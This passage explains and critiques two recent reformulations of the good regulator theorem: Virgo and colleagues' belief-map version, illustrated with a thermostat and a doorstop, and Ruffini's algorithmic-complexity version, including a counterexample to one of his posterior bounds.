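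For this to count as belief, B(x) has to change sensibly as sensor values arrive. Someone who knows that the environment is in a set B, takes an action a and then receives a value v can work out where the environment may be now:

update(B, a, v) = all y′ such that some y in B, under action a, leads to y′ and v

Virgo and colleagues call a belief map *consistent* if update(B(x), a, v) is contained in B(x′) for every agent state x and sensor value v, where a is the action taken in x and x′ is the agent's next state. In the cycle, the heating thermostat starts with the belief that the room is at 20 to 23 °C, so after one step of heating the room must be at 21 to 24 °C. The sensor value "middle" narrows this to 21 to 23 °C. The thermostat keeps heating, and its belief is again 20 to 23 °C. The definition allows this loss of precision because an agent may forget what it doesn't need.

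A second map assigns to each agent state x the environment states that would satisfy the agent's goal:

N(x) = {y : (x, y) is in the good set}

The agent is a *subjective* good regulator if its belief map is consistent, at least one of its states has a non-empty belief, and B(x) is always contained in N(x). In other words, it always believes its goal is met.

The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, with a given good set and regulating set, if and only if it is a subjective good regulator with the corresponding B and N and with the environment itself as its model. Each part of one definition matches a part of the other. The regulating set is non-empty exactly when some belief B(x) is non-empty, and it lies inside the good set exactly when every B(x) lies inside N(x). If (x, y) is in the regulating set and the next joint state is (x′, y′), the machines stay in the set exactly when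 y′ belongs to B(x′). The possible values of y′ are the members of update(B(x), a, v), so requiring the machines to stay in the set is the same as the consistency condition.

Virgo and colleagues write that the two maps are the two sets "in disguise", and the theorem is closer to a restatement than to a discovery about how regulators work internally. Unlike the 1970 theorem, though, it covers every good regulator, including unnecessarily complex ones.

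### Unlikely states and impossible sensor values

All joint states in the regulating set count equally. If the set includes heating at 19 °C, the thermostat has to handle that joint state as reliably as any other, even if it occurs only once in a million steps. It also has to do so for all future steps, whereas H(Z) covers a single occasion, so this definition fits survival better. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set for an organism might consist of all the states in which it still exists.

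The definition requires only that *some* regulating set exist. Since nothing is random, the environment's state must include all future weather. Suppose an unheated room would stay at 22 °C throughout one exceptionally mild winter. A controller that never heats is then a good regulator, with that one winter as its regulating set. An observer who cares about hard frosts must require the set to include them, just as Sommerhoff's goal-set condition covers only the disturbances that a designer lists.

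The consistency condition also doesn't constrain what the thermostat believes after it heats for a step and then receives "low". This never happens in the cycle, because the room is at 21 °C or above after heating. The updated set for that sensor value is therefore empty, and the empty set is contained in every set. If a manufacturer altered the thermostat to shut down for good when it received "low" after heating, it would still be a good regulator with consistent beliefs, with the cycle as its regulating set. The shut-down state has an empty belief, which Virgo and colleagues call "absurd" and compare to believing that 0 = 1.

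If someone opens a window and the room drops to 19 °C while the thermostat is heating, the original thermostat warms the room again. The altered one heats for one more step, receives "low" at 20 °C and shuts down, and the room keeps getting colder. An observer who considered only the cycle would have had no reason to prefer the original. The difference appears in the largest regulating sets, which have twelve joint states for the original and ten for the altered thermostat. The observer chooses the regulating set, and that choice determines which sensor values count as impossible.

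Virgo and colleagues say that it is not obvious how to extend the theorem to random environments, but that it would be straightforward to allow several possible next states without giving them probabilities. The regulator would then have to handle every listed possibility, however unlikely. If the heater could break down on any night and leave the room at 10 °C, no regulating set would exist, even if breakdowns were rare. The designer would have to leave breakdowns off the list or add cold rooms to the good set. The average-case criteria instead include rare failures but give them very little weight.

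### A doorstop with beliefs

A doorstop has one state, one action and one sensor value. If it keeps the door open, the theorem applies to it, so an observer can interpret it as having a model of its surroundings. Under this interpretation, its only belief is that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set, and this belief never needs updating because the environment never leaves that set.

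This interpretation is trivial even if the regulating set is very complicated, because the belief doesn't depend on anything that happens to the doorstop. Conant and Ashby's definition has the same problem with a switch jammed in one position. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective who eliminates suspects one by one and whose beliefs change with each clue. The thermostat is much more like the doorstop, since its two beliefs, 20 to 23 °C and 21 to 24 °C, mostly overlap.

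Virgo and colleagues, who presented the theorem at an artificial life conference in October 2025, explain simple creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model by saying that their models are trivial. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice to start any design by building a model. Someone who wants a doorstop gains nothing from modelling the door first. They don't provide a measure of how trivial a model is, so the theorem alone can't distinguish a system with a trivial model, such as a doorstop, from one with a substantial model, such as a detective.

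The beliefs also depend partly on the observer, who decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which regulating set to use. If the observer uses the cycle as the regulating set, the heating thermostat's belief is that the room is no colder than 20 °C, whereas with the largest set its belief allows for 19 °C. Virgo and colleagues regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real properties of the machines, but they don't think it makes sense to ask which interpretation is correct.

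### Success as a shorter description

Ruffini keeps the idea that a good regulator makes outcomes more regular, but measures regularity in a single record. The *algorithmic complexity* K of a record is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints the results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has to contain more or less the whole list. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant.

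The world and the regulator are again deterministic, and they interact for a fixed number of steps. Ruffini compares the world's output when the regulator is on with its output when the regulator sends only zeros. The regulator is good if the fall in complexity is positive:

Δ = K(off) − K(on) > 0

As with entropy, a reliably bad result can score well, because the 350 °F thermostat produces a very simple record. Ruffini suggests recording the error instead of the temperature, but a constant error of 280 °F is just as simple. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026), the version published in *Entropy*, lists the reward for trivially predictable outcomes as a weakness of the 1970 theorem, but the new measure has the same weakness.

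In place of Conant and Ashby's response map, Ruffini defines a model by shared information. Let W be the shortest program for the world and C the shortest program for the regulator. The information they share is the number of bits saved by describing them together:

M(W:C) = K(W) + K(C) − K(W, C)

The regulator contains a model of the world if M is positive, apart from small logarithmic terms.

Ruffini doesn't need p(S), but the theorem does use a probability distribution, over programs. A program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it. The derivation goes as follows, with c as a constant:

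1. The posterior of a pair, given the on record, is the pair's weight divided by the total weight of all programs that print the record. This is at most c · 2^(K(on) − K(W, C)).
2. By the definition of M, K(W, C) equals K(W) + K(C) − M(W:C).
3. The world's program is enough to produce the off record, so K(W) is at least K(off), up to a constant.

Together these give

P(W, C | on) ≤ c · 2^(M(W:C) − Δ − K(C))

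Ruffini then drops K(C), which can only weaken the bound, and concludes that the upper bound on a pair's posterior halves for each bit by which M is less than Δ. If Δ is 100 bits and M is 10, the posterior is at most c · 2^(−90).

### Favoured, but seldom necessary

The dropped term matters because a regulator can't share more information than it contains, so M is at most about K(C). With that term included, the bound never rises much above c · 2^(−Δ), however much information the two programs share. A large fall in complexity makes every individual pair improbable, because only a long world program can produce a complicated off record. Shared information is still favoured when two pairs explain the same record and their separate programs have the same lengths. The pair with one more bit of shared information then has a joint program one bit shorter and about twice the posterior.

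Ruffini also claims that the *total* posterior of all pairs whose M falls short of Δ by at least k bits is at most a constant times 2^(−k). This doesn't follow from the bound on each pair, because there may be very many pairs. Suppose the world's program stores a million random bits and plays them as noise unless the regulator presses a mute button, which it always does. The record is all zeros with the regulator on and noise with it off, so Δ is about a million bits. But "always press" is a very short program, so M can be only a few bits. Each noise string has a weight of roughly 2^(−1,000,000), but there are 2^1,000,000 of them. Their combined posterior stays above a fixed positive value however long the noise is, whereas Ruffini's claim would make it practically zero.

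Now suppose the world has no mute button, and the regulator cancels the noise bit by bit from a stored copy. The fall in complexity is the same, but M is about a million bits. Here the shared information really is necessary. Ruffini proves this for any arrangement in which one can work out the regulator's program from the world's program and the output. Apart from small terms,

K(on) ≥ K(C) − M(W:C)

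so if a long regulator program produces a simple output, it must share most of its information with the world.

Ruffini acknowledges that a single comparison of on and off doesn't prove that M is positive, and gives that as the reason for the probabilistic analysis. The conclusion drops this qualification and states that successful regulation implies shared information. *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026), a follow-up preprint that is not peer-reviewed, also drops it and says that the regulator "carries a model of what it regulates" by the algorithmic theorem.

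Δ is also hard to measure, because no program can compute K for every record. Ruffini recommends a file compressor such as gzip, which gives an upper limit on K. This limit can be far above K for data such as the binary digits of π, which a short program can generate but an ordinary compressor can hardly shorten. An estimate of Δ from the difference between two upper limits can therefore be too high or too low.

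### What one record can say about states outside it

For a heating controller, suppose the record marks each of a million nights as a success or a failure. Ignoring fixed overheads, failures lengthen its shortest program roughly as follows:

| Failures in a million nights | Extra bits |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One, on an arbitrary night | 20 |
| 10,000, at irregular intervals | 81,000 |
| 10,000, on every hundredth night | 10 |

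A single failure adds about 20 bits, the number needed to specify one night out of a million. Spread over the whole record, that is about 0.00002 bits a night, nearly the same as the entropy for a one-in-a-million chance of failure. The two are close because, as Ruffini notes, complexity per step approaches the entropy rate for a random source whose statistics don't change. The last row shows where the two measures differ. H(Z) depends only on how often failures occur, so it is the same whether they are regular or irregular, but a short program can describe the regular ones.

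A controller's behaviour in states that never occur in the record does not affect Δ. Two controllers that behave identically on all the recorded nights have the same on and off records, and therefore the same Δ, even if one of them would let the pipes burst on an unrecorded night at −25 °C. The posterior over world programs may still favour some prediction about such a night, but only because some programs are shorter than others. Ruffini describes a world whose last step multiplies a hidden quantity u by the regulator's signal. If the signal is always zero, so is the output, and the record contains almost no information about how the world calculates u.

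The off record can include states that the regulator prevents. Without heating, the pipes might freeze in the first week, which would affect K(off) even though they never freeze with the controller on. The off record shows what the world does without regulation, but not how the controller would respond to frozen pipes. Getting this record also requires repeating the same winter with the controller off, which is easy in a simulation but impossible in a real house.

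For the controller's response at −25 °C, the three criteria compare like this:

| Criterion | The response can matter if | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal H(Z) | p(S) gives the night a positive probability | Close to zero if the night is rare enough |
| Regulating set | The chosen set includes the night | Same as for any other state |
| Fall in complexity | The night occurs in the record | About 20 bits for one failure in a million nights |

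Ruffini's criterion can leave out more than minimal entropy does. A night with positive probability under p(S) may be missing from the record, and the controller may fail on it even if it occurs, because any positive Δ counts as success. A regulating set can include nights that have never happened and count them as fully as any others. It can also exclude nights that happen every winter, which a regulator must take into account to be exactly optimal under the entropy criterion.
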